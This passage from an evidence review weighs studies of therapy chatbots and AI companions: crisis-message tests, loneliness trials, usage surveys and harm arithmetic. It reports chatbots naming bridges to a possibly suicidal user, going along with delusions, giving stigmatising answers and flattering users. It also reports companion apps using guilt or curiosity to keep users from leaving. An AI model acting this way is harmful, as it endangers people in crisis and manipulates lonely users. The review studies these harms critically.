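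Blind rating is a strength, and it makes the company's involvement less worrying. But a transcript rating measures how skilful a session looks to another clinician, not whether the patient gets better. It leaves out tone of voice, for instance, and anything a therapist learns about someone over several months. Participants rated the software and the therapists about equally.

Limbic also reports a recovery rate of 52% among the people who used its software most, against 33% among those who used it less. Nobody assigned people to different levels of use, so the difference could arise because people who are getting better find it easier to keep going. In Limbic's randomised trial, people given the app used it much more than the comparison group used the workbook, but they did not recover better.

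*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study, in which the model could hold a basic therapeutic conversation but struggled to apply particular treatment techniques consistently.

### Researchers posing as patients

Moore and colleagues sent chatbots the kinds of message that a patient in serious trouble might write, rather than having them treat people. To decide what a good reply would be, they reviewed ten guidelines and manuals that American and British health bodies publish or recommend for therapists. These agree on many points, including that a therapist should not stigmatise patients, go along with delusions or make suicide easier.

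Their first experiment measured stigma. The researchers described an imaginary person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, and varied the person's sex, race and education. They asked each model questions from a long-running American survey, such as whether it was willing to work closely with this person. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model, from Meta, 75% of the time. No model stigmatised the person with everyday troubles. Every model always objected to someone with alcohol dependence marrying into the family.

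These answers are hard to interpret because a chatbot has no family for anyone to marry into. The researchers accept that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a patient. It is also unclear how therapists would answer the marriage question.

The second experiment is closer to therapy. A psychiatrist on the team helped write two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Each message had its own yes-or-no test for the reply. In one message, the writer has just lost a job and asks about tall bridges in New York, and a reply fails if it names bridges. In another, the writer claims to be dead and wonders why everyone acts so normally, and a reply fails if it doesn't tell the writer that they are probably alive.

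GPT-4o marked the replies, including its own, which could have biased the marks. But the marking questions were narrow, and when two members of the team marked 100 replies, agreement was nearly perfect. To give the models a fair chance, the researchers put the clinical guidelines into the models' instructions and, in some runs, placed the message after part of a real therapy transcript.

Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time. They responded appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so for delusions only about 45% of the time. When a person claimed to be dead, none of the models told them they were alive. Five chatbots that the public could use for therapy did worse overall, at around 50%. Noni, the only one from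 a dedicated therapy platform, scored lowest, at about 40%.

All the models asked a deluded person to say more, which a therapist might reasonably do before gently disagreeing, and a test of a single reply can't show what would have come next. Naming bridges to someone who may be suicidal is a more serious failure because it is bad whatever comes next. The scores for the public chatbots are also based on just ten messages each, so one message changes a score by ten percentage points.

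### How far the results apply to newer models

The models in this test were released in 2024 or earlier, and Moore and colleagues limit their conclusions to systems similar to those of April 2025. Models have become far more capable since then, but greater capability did not reliably help within the test. The larger Llama 3.1 models gave no more appropriate replies overall than the smaller ones, although all the Llama 3.1 models did much better than a model from the previous generation.

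The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from ordinary sessions with screened participants. In the Swedish trial, GPT-5.1's feedback needed no corrections, but the model was commenting on exercises, and the researchers had excluded anyone at significant risk of suicide. We can infer little from this about what it would say to someone having a psychotic episode.

The researchers published their messages and code, so anyone can repeat the test on a current model. A perfect score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a newer model's training data may include the question about bridges. A fair test would need new messages that can't have been in the training data.

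### How both results can be true

A chatbot can reduce depression in a trial and still fail one in five simulated crises, because trials measure average symptoms, while simulations test only the chatbot's responses to worrying messages. Researchers also screen trial participants, often to exclude patients who would send such messages.

Trials are also too small to detect rare harm. Kuta reports no safety incidents, but only 104 of the participants had a chatbot. By the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 104, or one user in 35. To show with 95% confidence that a serious harm affects fewer than one user in 10,000, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 users and see no cases. Suicides that families have linked to chatbots could be far too rare to show up in any trial so far.

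Simulations have the opposite weakness, which is that they have no exposure. The risk of harm in a conversation is the product of three numbers:

Risk = chance of a dangerous moment × chance of a bad reply × chance that the bad reply does harm

Moore and colleagues measured only how often chatbots mishandle dangerous moments, not how often such moments occur. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous moment and the chatbot mishandles 20% of these, one conversation in 5,000 goes wrong. If one conversation in 50 contains such a moment, one in 250 goes wrong. Nobody can tell from the simulation which figure is closer to the truth, or how many people would act on a bad reply.

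The baseline matters here as well. A chatbot that mishandles 20% of such moments does so nearly three times as often as a therapist who mishandles 7%. The chatbot might still be better than having nobody to talk to, if the four good replies in five lead people to get help. It might also be worse, because a bad reply can give someone in crisis dangerous information, such as a list of bridges.

### When the average improves and some people get worse

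An average improvement can also hide people whom a treatment does not help. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. Depression fell a lot on average (d = 0.93), but 57.2% of participants were in a group that did not respond to the treatment. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement in the others would probably have happened without the chatbot.

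An average can hide people who get worse as well as people who don't respond. In an invented example, 1,000 people who would otherwise have had no help use a chatbot. It lowers the depression scores of 950 of them by 4 points each. The other 50 are prone to delusions, the chatbot agrees with them too readily, and their scores rise by 6 points.

| Users | People | Change per person | Total points |
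|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 950 | −4 | −3,800 |
| Users prone to delusions | 50 | +6 | +300 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | −3.5 | −3,500 |

Suppose a chatbot improves depression scores by 4 points for 95% of users and worsens them by 6 points for the other 5%. The average improvement is 3.5 points, the same as Therabot's advantage over the waiting list after four weeks. There is no particular reason to think Therabot's users divided this way, but the trial could easily have missed it. Around five of its roughly 100 users would have got worse. Individual changes in depression had a standard deviation of about 6 points in both groups, and those five people would have increased it to only about 6.4. If the researchers had screened them out, as they tried to do with people who had psychosis, they would have found an average improvement of 4 points, which would be correct for the people in the trial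 but too optimistic for the public.

The relocation ratio in points is 300/3,800, or about 0.08, so by this measure the chatbot removes far more harm than it creates. But a 6-point rise on a depression questionnaire is a poor measure of a psychotic episode, and a few very bad outcomes among the 50 could change one's view of the whole product.

The ratio also depends on the assumption that none of the 1,000 would have seen a therapist. Suppose 300 of the 950 would have, and that therapy would have lowered their scores by 6 points. The chatbot lowers their scores by 4, so they count as successes in a before-and-after comparison, but each is 2 points worse off than with therapy. The new harm rises to 900 points, and the harm removed is 2,600 points among the 650 who would have had no help. The ratio rises to 0.35 and the average benefit falls from 3.5 points to 1.7, even though the chatbot lowers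 scores by as much as before.

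## Experiments and long-term studies of AI companions

People use therapy chatbots to get better and AI companions for company. The argument for replacing a human friend or partner with an AI companion is that it is always available and can't hit, exploit or leave anyone, so it spares people loneliness and bad relationships. Most of the research is about loneliness. Whether a companion reduces it depends on what the user would otherwise be doing, such as sitting alone, watching videos or talking to a person.

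### Fifteen minutes of company

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to a chatbot that the researchers presented as human. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
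|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot beat doing nothing by about 12 points and YouTube by about 4, and roughly tied with a person. The gap between the chatbot and doing nothing is clear, but people doing nothing had to put away every device, and few lonely people spend an evening that way. The advantage over YouTube is uncertain because the paper's test statistics imply a 95% interval from about 1 point in YouTube's favour to 8 in the chatbot's. The same statistics are also consistent with a person being up to 7 points better than the chatbot, so the experiment can't establish that the two are equally good company.

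The groups were small partly because the researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, mostly over one confusing check question. The findings held when the researchers included those people.

The human in this experiment was also a stranger doing the same paid task, which is a low standard for human company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another study, in which texting a randomly assigned peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person, though, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

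De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell during the chat on all seven days, by 5.9 points on average (d = 0.20), but the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Users averaged 36.6 before their chats, while the group without a chatbot averaged 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, slightly faster in the one without a chatbot.

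A further experiment with 1,381 people suggests that the relief comes from the conversation and not just from spending time at a screen. A friendly companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could do little except convert units and correct grammar made no difference. People felt far more "heard" by the companion than by either of the others.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

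A longer study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

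Most of the differences between the assigned groups were small. For a given amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversations did.

Participants who talked for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, but they didn't assign anyone to talk for longer. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and chat more, and adjusting for starting scores can't account for that. Longer chats might still cause loneliness, but this study can't separate the two explanations.

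In the randomised comparison, people with the engaging voice talked for about 6 minutes a day, while people who typed spent about 4. The main analysis compares them as if they had spent equal time, so it would miss any harm the voice causes by keeping people talking longer.

Every participant had a chatbot, so the study has no comparison group without one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, much less than someone who spends every evening with a companion.

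### Warm and cold versions of the same chatbot

An AI companion differs from an assistant mainly in how much its behaviour encourages a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version each for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

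People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but only 4 by the twentieth. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and connection to others combined). The study was large enough to rule out benefits above about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.10 for social health.

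But warmth did increase attachment. People given a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Of all participants, 23% came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder about parting from it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is an early warning and doesn't show how many people were addicted, since a person can be sad to say goodbye without being addicted.

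The trial compares kinds of chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better than having none. It suggests that the friendliness that makes a chatbot feel like a companion increases users' attachment without improving their health, at least over a month and in the general population. People assigned to discuss their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics.

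### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can study how chatbots affect existing users by having them stop using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than 30 such assistants on participants' browsers.

The people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people face to face. Their mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey.

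Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT most often to get things done, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said that during the ban they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. An AI system may therefore replace contact with other people even when its users don't want a companion.

Participants knew whether they were giving up AI, and those who gave it up may have expected to feel more sociable. The study also recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to a chatbot.

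An AI companion can relieve loneliness in the short term and still increase it in the long term. The scale in the 15-minute experiments has a standard deviation of around 30 points, so 0.10 standard deviations is about 3 points. Suppose a daily chat lowers loneliness by 6 points for two hours, but relying on AI raises it by 3 points all day because the user sees fewer people. Over 16 waking hours, the chat removes 12 point-hours of loneliness and the reliance adds 48, a relocation ratio of 4. If the relief lasted eight hours, the ratio would be 1. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after each chat and again the next day, but not in between, so how long the relief lasts is unknown. The 3-point figure comes from people who mostly used AI for work, and using it for companionship could have a larger or smaller effect.

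### Following users for a year

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, cover longer periods but don't assign anyone to use a chatbot. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

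Whether social chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The broader measure is probably better, so the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots seems stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

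*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Character.AI is one of the companies that families have sued. About a year later, the researchers surveyed 439 of the users again, and a quarter of those had stopped using the service. Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second. People who were using companions heavily at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

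The researchers interpret this as companions displacing human contact. But they measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so people who became depressed, stopped going out and began chatting more would produce the same pattern. The estimated effect of early use on well-being through later use is also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika. Their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In 18 interviews, companion users often said they had started using a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. A break-up could make someone's posts sadder even without a companion, and when it comes just before the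 person signs up, its effect is hard to separate from the companion's.

### Lonely teenagers and AI friends

The same difficulty affects the largest survey of young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people with an AI companion must also have a human friend.

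A survey taken once can't show whether loneliness or companion use came first. Suppose 300 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers use a companion, as do a quarter of the other 700. If the companion has no effect on loneliness, 46% of its users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. If it instead cures the loneliness of one in five lonely users, the share among users falls to 37%, still well above 22%. A companion that helped people would therefore look harmful in a one-time survey.

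Some third factor might also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Gallup found that young people with no friendships of any kind often lacked a trusted adult outside the family. A teenager in that position could well be lonely and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

For many young people, the realistic alternative to an AI companion at midnight is TikTok, so the survey's findings on other media are a useful baseline. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. Those who scroll to cope rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with a friend in person. These ratings measure how helpful scrolling felt, and a person can feel better for an hour but become lonelier over a year.

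### Flattery and difficult goodbyes

A companion that never criticises people may also never tell them they are wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on what users prefer, which rewards flattery and agreement. Kirk and colleagues' trial shows one risk of training on preferences. The appeal of the warm versions faded, so ratings from a single session would have overstated how much people liked them after a month. The trial did not test flattery separately, so there is better evidence for why companions would flatter people than for how much harm the flattery does.

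*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined whether companion apps pressure users not to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations with six popular apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then checked whether the app's reply used guilt, neediness, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user there.

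| App | Goodbyes that met emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave. Advertising gives an app a reason to keep its users, and the two worst apps carry ads, but so does Chai. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some users may have chosen a possessive character on purpose.

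Users often leave without saying goodbye. A farewell appeared in 11.5% of real conversations with Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If those shares held on the five apps, between 4 and 9% of conversations would include this kind of pressure. The share would be higher among devoted users, who say goodbye more often.

Pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye works, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed another 16 seconds on average after a polite farewell, and 98 seconds when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them. Appeals to guilt or neediness had smaller effects. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer after the "one more thing" message. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither. Another minute or so is a small harm, and the experiment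 didn't test whether such tactics make people lonelier or keep them using an app for months. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, which may give companies a reason to stop using them.

Human partners also make people feel guilty for leaving, and the audit had no human comparison, so this may not be a new failure mode. It is still a problem for the substitution argument, which depends on machines lacking the human causes of bad behaviour, because a chatbot that does not fear being alone can still repeat what frightened or controlling people say.

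### Companions that change or disappear

An AI companion cannot decide to leave, but the company that runs it can change it or shut it down. De Freitas and colleagues recount that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this kind of distress isn't confined to devoted users of companion apps. Its participants came from the general population, and their sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot.

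A break-up usually ends one relationship, but a change to a companion app can affect all its users on the same day, much as a software fault can stop a fleet of robotaxis. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects are likely to depend on the kind of disruption and the design of the service. Estimating the rate of harm would require counting everyone affected, including users who switched to another app without distress. Researchers may be able to use closures as natural experiments, because users don't choose when they happen.

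People also tell companions things they might not tell anyone else. Participants in the British trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, well above their scores for the other signs of attachment. Warm versions raised this rating slightly. Conversations about feelings raised it more, and the gap grew over the month. The ratings indicate how much private material a company could collect, but they don't measure how often it leaks. A friend can also betray a secret, but one breach of a company's records could expose the secrets of all its users.

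### Abuse and grooming

The other half of the argument is that companions spare people relationships in which someone hits or exploits them. The large studies of companions were not designed to test this. Fang and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured outcomes such as loneliness, well-being, attachment and contact with other people. They did not measure abuse by a partner or online grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to exploit the child, so their results don't show how much abuse, if any, companions prevent.

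These studies could even count a benefit of this kind as a harm. If a woman spends less time with a violent boyfriend because she has a chatbot to talk to, a survey would record a fall in human contact, just as it would if she saw less of the sister who would have noticed her bruises. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask whom people were seeing less of. A companion might also make a bad relationship bearable enough for someone to stay in it.

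The argument that chatbots reduce grooming holds only if young people talk to them instead of to strangers online. Gallup found that those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. If chatbots were simply replacing such contacts, one would expect the opposite. But people who spend more time online probably have more online-only friends and also use chatbots more, so the finding doesn't rule out that some teenagers talk to fewer strangers because they have a chatbot.

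## Surveys of what chatbot users gave up

In the invented example of 1,000 chatbot users, the average benefit fell by half if 300 of them would otherwise have seen a therapist. Researchers have mostly tried to find out how many real users gave up a therapist by asking users what they did before and what they do now.

### Fewer visits, more visits or no change

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. In a typical week, 35% used a chatbot or similar AI tool to deal with mental health concerns, which could be anything from personal difficulties to illness. Most did so on one or two days. About 5.5% of the whole sample were heavy users, who did so every day or for long stretches on several days a week.

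Of the 638 people who used AI this way, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some time. The researchers asked them whether they had seen professionals more or less often since they started using AI.

| Group | People | Fewer visits | No change | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asked | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| In treatment at the time | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Treated only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
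| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Twice as many people had cut back on therapy visits as had increased them. Among those still in treatment it was the other way round, but that group is bound to look more loyal to therapy, because anyone who gave it up altogether would be in the group treated only in the past. The result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots encourage patients to see their therapists more.

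The past group included 118 of the 145 people who reported fewer visits. It also included 29 people who said they now saw professionals more often, although they weren't seeing one. Some may have gone back for a while and stopped again, and others may have misread the question.

People who had thought about killing themselves in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health. But their odds of being heavy users were 2.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9), after adjusting for symptoms of depression and anxiety and other factors. The survey gives little direct evidence that suicidal people are replacing therapists with chatbots, even though half of the heavy users had cut back on professional help. Among AI users who had ever seen a professional, 30% of those with suicidal thoughts reported fewer visits, compared with 28% of the rest.

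### People who would have stopped anyway

Most therapy eventually ends, so someone who first tried ChatGPT in February and finished a course of therapy in March would truthfully report fewer visits since starting with AI, even if the two were unrelated. Ueda and colleagues asked about timing but not reasons, and they put the question only to AI users. If, say, 20% of similar people who never used AI had also cut back over the same period, chatbots would explain only about 8 of the 28 percentage points.

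The figure could also be too low, because people who never started therapy can't report fewer visits. The survey included 127 AI users who had never seen a professional, and some of them might have looked for one if they hadn't had a chatbot.

The results are also uncertain because people had to recall when they began using AI and how often they saw a therapist before that. For this reason, Ueda and colleagues describe the results as perceived changes.

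Fewer visits also don't necessarily mean worse health. Of the 145 people who had cut back, 43% had moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety when they took the survey, compared with 49% of the other 366. This gives no sign that cutting back hurt people, but people also leave therapy because they feel better, which would produce the same gap. The survey didn't measure symptoms before people cut back, so it can't show whether anyone got worse.

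The survey invitation didn't mention AI, so it shouldn't have attracted chatbot enthusiasts in particular. Still, the participants belonged to a commercial panel of people who take surveys online, and they may use chatbots more than most people do. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled a random sample of 1,343 American adults in February and March. It found that 28% of those aged 18 to 29, and 18% of those aged 30 to 49, had used AI for mental health information or advice at least once in the past year. Both figures are below the 35% of Ueda's sample who did so every week, though the questions differed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users.

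KFF also found that 42% of people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional, give or take 8 percentage points. The others did not necessarily give anything up. Some will have had a problem that didn't call for a professional, and some had no professional to go to. People without health insurance were about twice as likely as insured people to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%). Among people who used AI for any kind of health advice, 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. For these people, the alternative to the chatbot was probably a search engine or no help at all.

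### Chatbots alongside treatment

Several other surveys suggest that people mostly use chatbots in addition to professional care. In McBain and colleagues' survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot for advice. Among those who hadn't, the share works out to about 17%.

Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 Belgian adults and 73 psychology students who used chatbots for mental health support. Of the adults who answered a question about treatment, 42% were in treatment and another 40% had been in the past. One person described using AI for support between therapy sessions. Another said they got much more out of it than from years of therapy, which sounds more like a replacement.

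These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that people add chatbots to treatment rather than replace it. People in treatment tend to have more serious problems, so they may turn to every source of help more often. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it, compared with almost half of those with severe distress. The Belgian researchers also recruited participants through LinkedIn, lectures and articles, which probably attracted people interested in therapy. And we can't tell from a single survey whether a patient has added a chatbot to treatment or is in the process of leaving treatment.

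The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists. About a third (35%) said they had patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional, and 33% had patients who used it to assist their treatment. As for harm, 36% said patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as a psychologist with 20. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to respond. More importantly for the baseline, psychologists can describe only the patients they have, so the survey misses people who left therapy for a chatbot.

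### Students and other adults

Whether a chatbot replaces a therapist may depend on the user. Park, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, surveyed 1,155 students at an American university and 651 adults nationwide. They conclude that students tend to treat AI and therapy as complements, using each to fill gaps left by the other, while adults more often treat them as substitutes. They attribute this difference to access, since students have campus counselling and can combine the two, while adults face higher costs and may have to choose.

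The clearest support is that 9.7% of students and 29.8% of adults picked "therapist substitute" as one of the roles AI can play in mental health. But the adults were also more likely to pick friend, motivational coach and emotional support, so they may just have been more enthusiastic about AI. The cost explanation also fits badly with the study's finding that the adults rated therapists as more affordable than the students did.

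There were also signs that AI and therapists were competing for the students. Those who doubted that therapists were reliable were keener to use AI, and those who worried about AI and privacy were keener to see a therapist. In the spring of 2025, Park and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Their finding suggests a reasonable hypothesis about which users give up care, but it doesn't provide a figure comparable to Ueda's 28%.

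### When the total turns from gain to loss

If about 28% of users did swap effective care for a weaker tool, would chatbots still do more good than harm? Suppose that 28 of every 100 users leave therapy for a chatbot and that the other 72 would otherwise have had no help. Therapy lowers a depression score by t points compared with no help, and the chatbot lowers it by c points. The 72 gain c points each, while the 28 lose t − c points each. The average change is:

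0.72c − 0.28(t − c) = c − 0.28t

Because 28% of users swap therapy for the chatbot, users as a group gain only if it delivers more than 28% of therapy's benefit. If therapy is worth 6 points, the chatbot must be worth more than 1.68.

| Chatbot's benefit over no help | Gain for the 72 | Loss for the 28 | Net for 100 users | Relocation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 216 | 84 | +132 | 0.39 |
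| 2 points | 144 | 112 | +32 | 0.78 |
| 1.68 points | 121 | 121 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 point | 72 | 140 | −68 | 1.94 |

All these effects are invented, but the pooled trial results, 0.40 for depression and 0.03 for anxiety, roughly indicate where the real ones might lie. If the chatbot effect were 0.40, therapy would need a very large effect, above 1.4, before the swaps outweighed the gains. If it were 0.03, a therapy effect of 0.11 would be enough, which any worthwhile therapy should achieve. But the chatbots in those trials were built for therapy, and most people use a general-purpose one.

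The break-even point also moves with assumptions that no survey has tested:

- If half of the 28 would have stopped therapy anyway, only 14 people lose by the swap, and the chatbot needs to be worth just 0.84 points.
- If 36 of the 72 already have a therapist and gain nothing extra from the chatbot, it needs to be worth about 2.6 points.
- If the chatbot also persuades 14 of the 72 to see a therapist they would otherwise have avoided, it needs to be worth about 1 point.

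The calculation treats everyone who cut back on therapy as having lost it completely. Someone who goes from weekly to fortnightly sessions probably loses much less than 6 points, in which case 28% is too pessimistic.

The required benefit is higher for heavy users. Half of them had cut back on therapy, so by the same formula a chatbot would have to provide half the benefit of therapy to avoid harming them as a group.

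A positive total does not always mean the trade was worthwhile. In the table's second row, 72 people improve by 2 points, which is below Kuta's 3.3-point threshold for a meaningful change, while the other 28 end up 4 points worse off than they would have been.

### Conversations that therapists don't hear about

People who keep seeing a therapist don't always tell them about the chatbot. Of the 111 Belgian adults in treatment, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist they used one. Among those treated in the past, 88% had not. But about nine in ten of the adults had begun using chatbots this way within roughly the past year, so some had probably finished therapy before they started. Of the 42 students with experience of treatment, 35 had not told their therapist.

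*Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) describes a larger survey by a European therapy platform, in which 72% of 300 therapists had heard at least one client talk about using AI. According to the article's headline, six in ten clients do not tell their therapist they use AI, but according to its text, six in ten do.

Most of the young users McBain and colleagues surveyed had told nobody about the chatbot, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Those who had talked to a physician about their mental health were no more likely than the others to have told someone, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Patients have always kept things from their therapists, but McBain and colleagues know of no figures on how often young people hide ordinary therapy from their parents, so it is hard to say whether secrecy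 about chatbots is unusual.

It can still matter a great deal for treatment. Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, told Scientific American that some features of chatbots are "antithetical to what a clinician would do", chiefly their tendency to agree with users. Suppose a therapist is helping a woman with health anxiety to stop asking for reassurance about every headache. She stops asking her husband and her doctor, but asks ChatGPT instead, ten times a night. To the therapist, she seems to be following the plan without improving, so the therapist may change a treatment that would have worked.

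Keeping something from a therapist is riskier when it involves suicidal thoughts. A patient who tells a therapist about them can expect questions about plans and means, and perhaps a phone call the next day. If the patient tells only the chatbot, the therapist may record no current risk. In a poll of 197 British practitioners that Newton (2026) reports in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight of chatbots. Many users have a clinician, but that clinician can't oversee chatbot conversations they don't know about.

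Secrecy also distorts any count of harm that relies on therapists. In a group of 100 patients who use a chatbot during treatment, 64 would do so secretly at the rate in the Belgian sample. If the chatbot made five of the 100 worse, and secrecy were unrelated to who got worse, therapists would know about the chatbot in about two of the five cases. They would see the other three deteriorate too, but would have no reason to connect it with AI. They would also miss many of the benefits, crediting therapy for improvement that came partly from a chatbot.

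## Health studies of moderators and of the workers who train AI

Health studies of content moderators survey people who currently hold the job. They therefore miss any harm to moderators who have left, and to people who look at the same kind of material to train or test AI systems.

### How much illness moderators have

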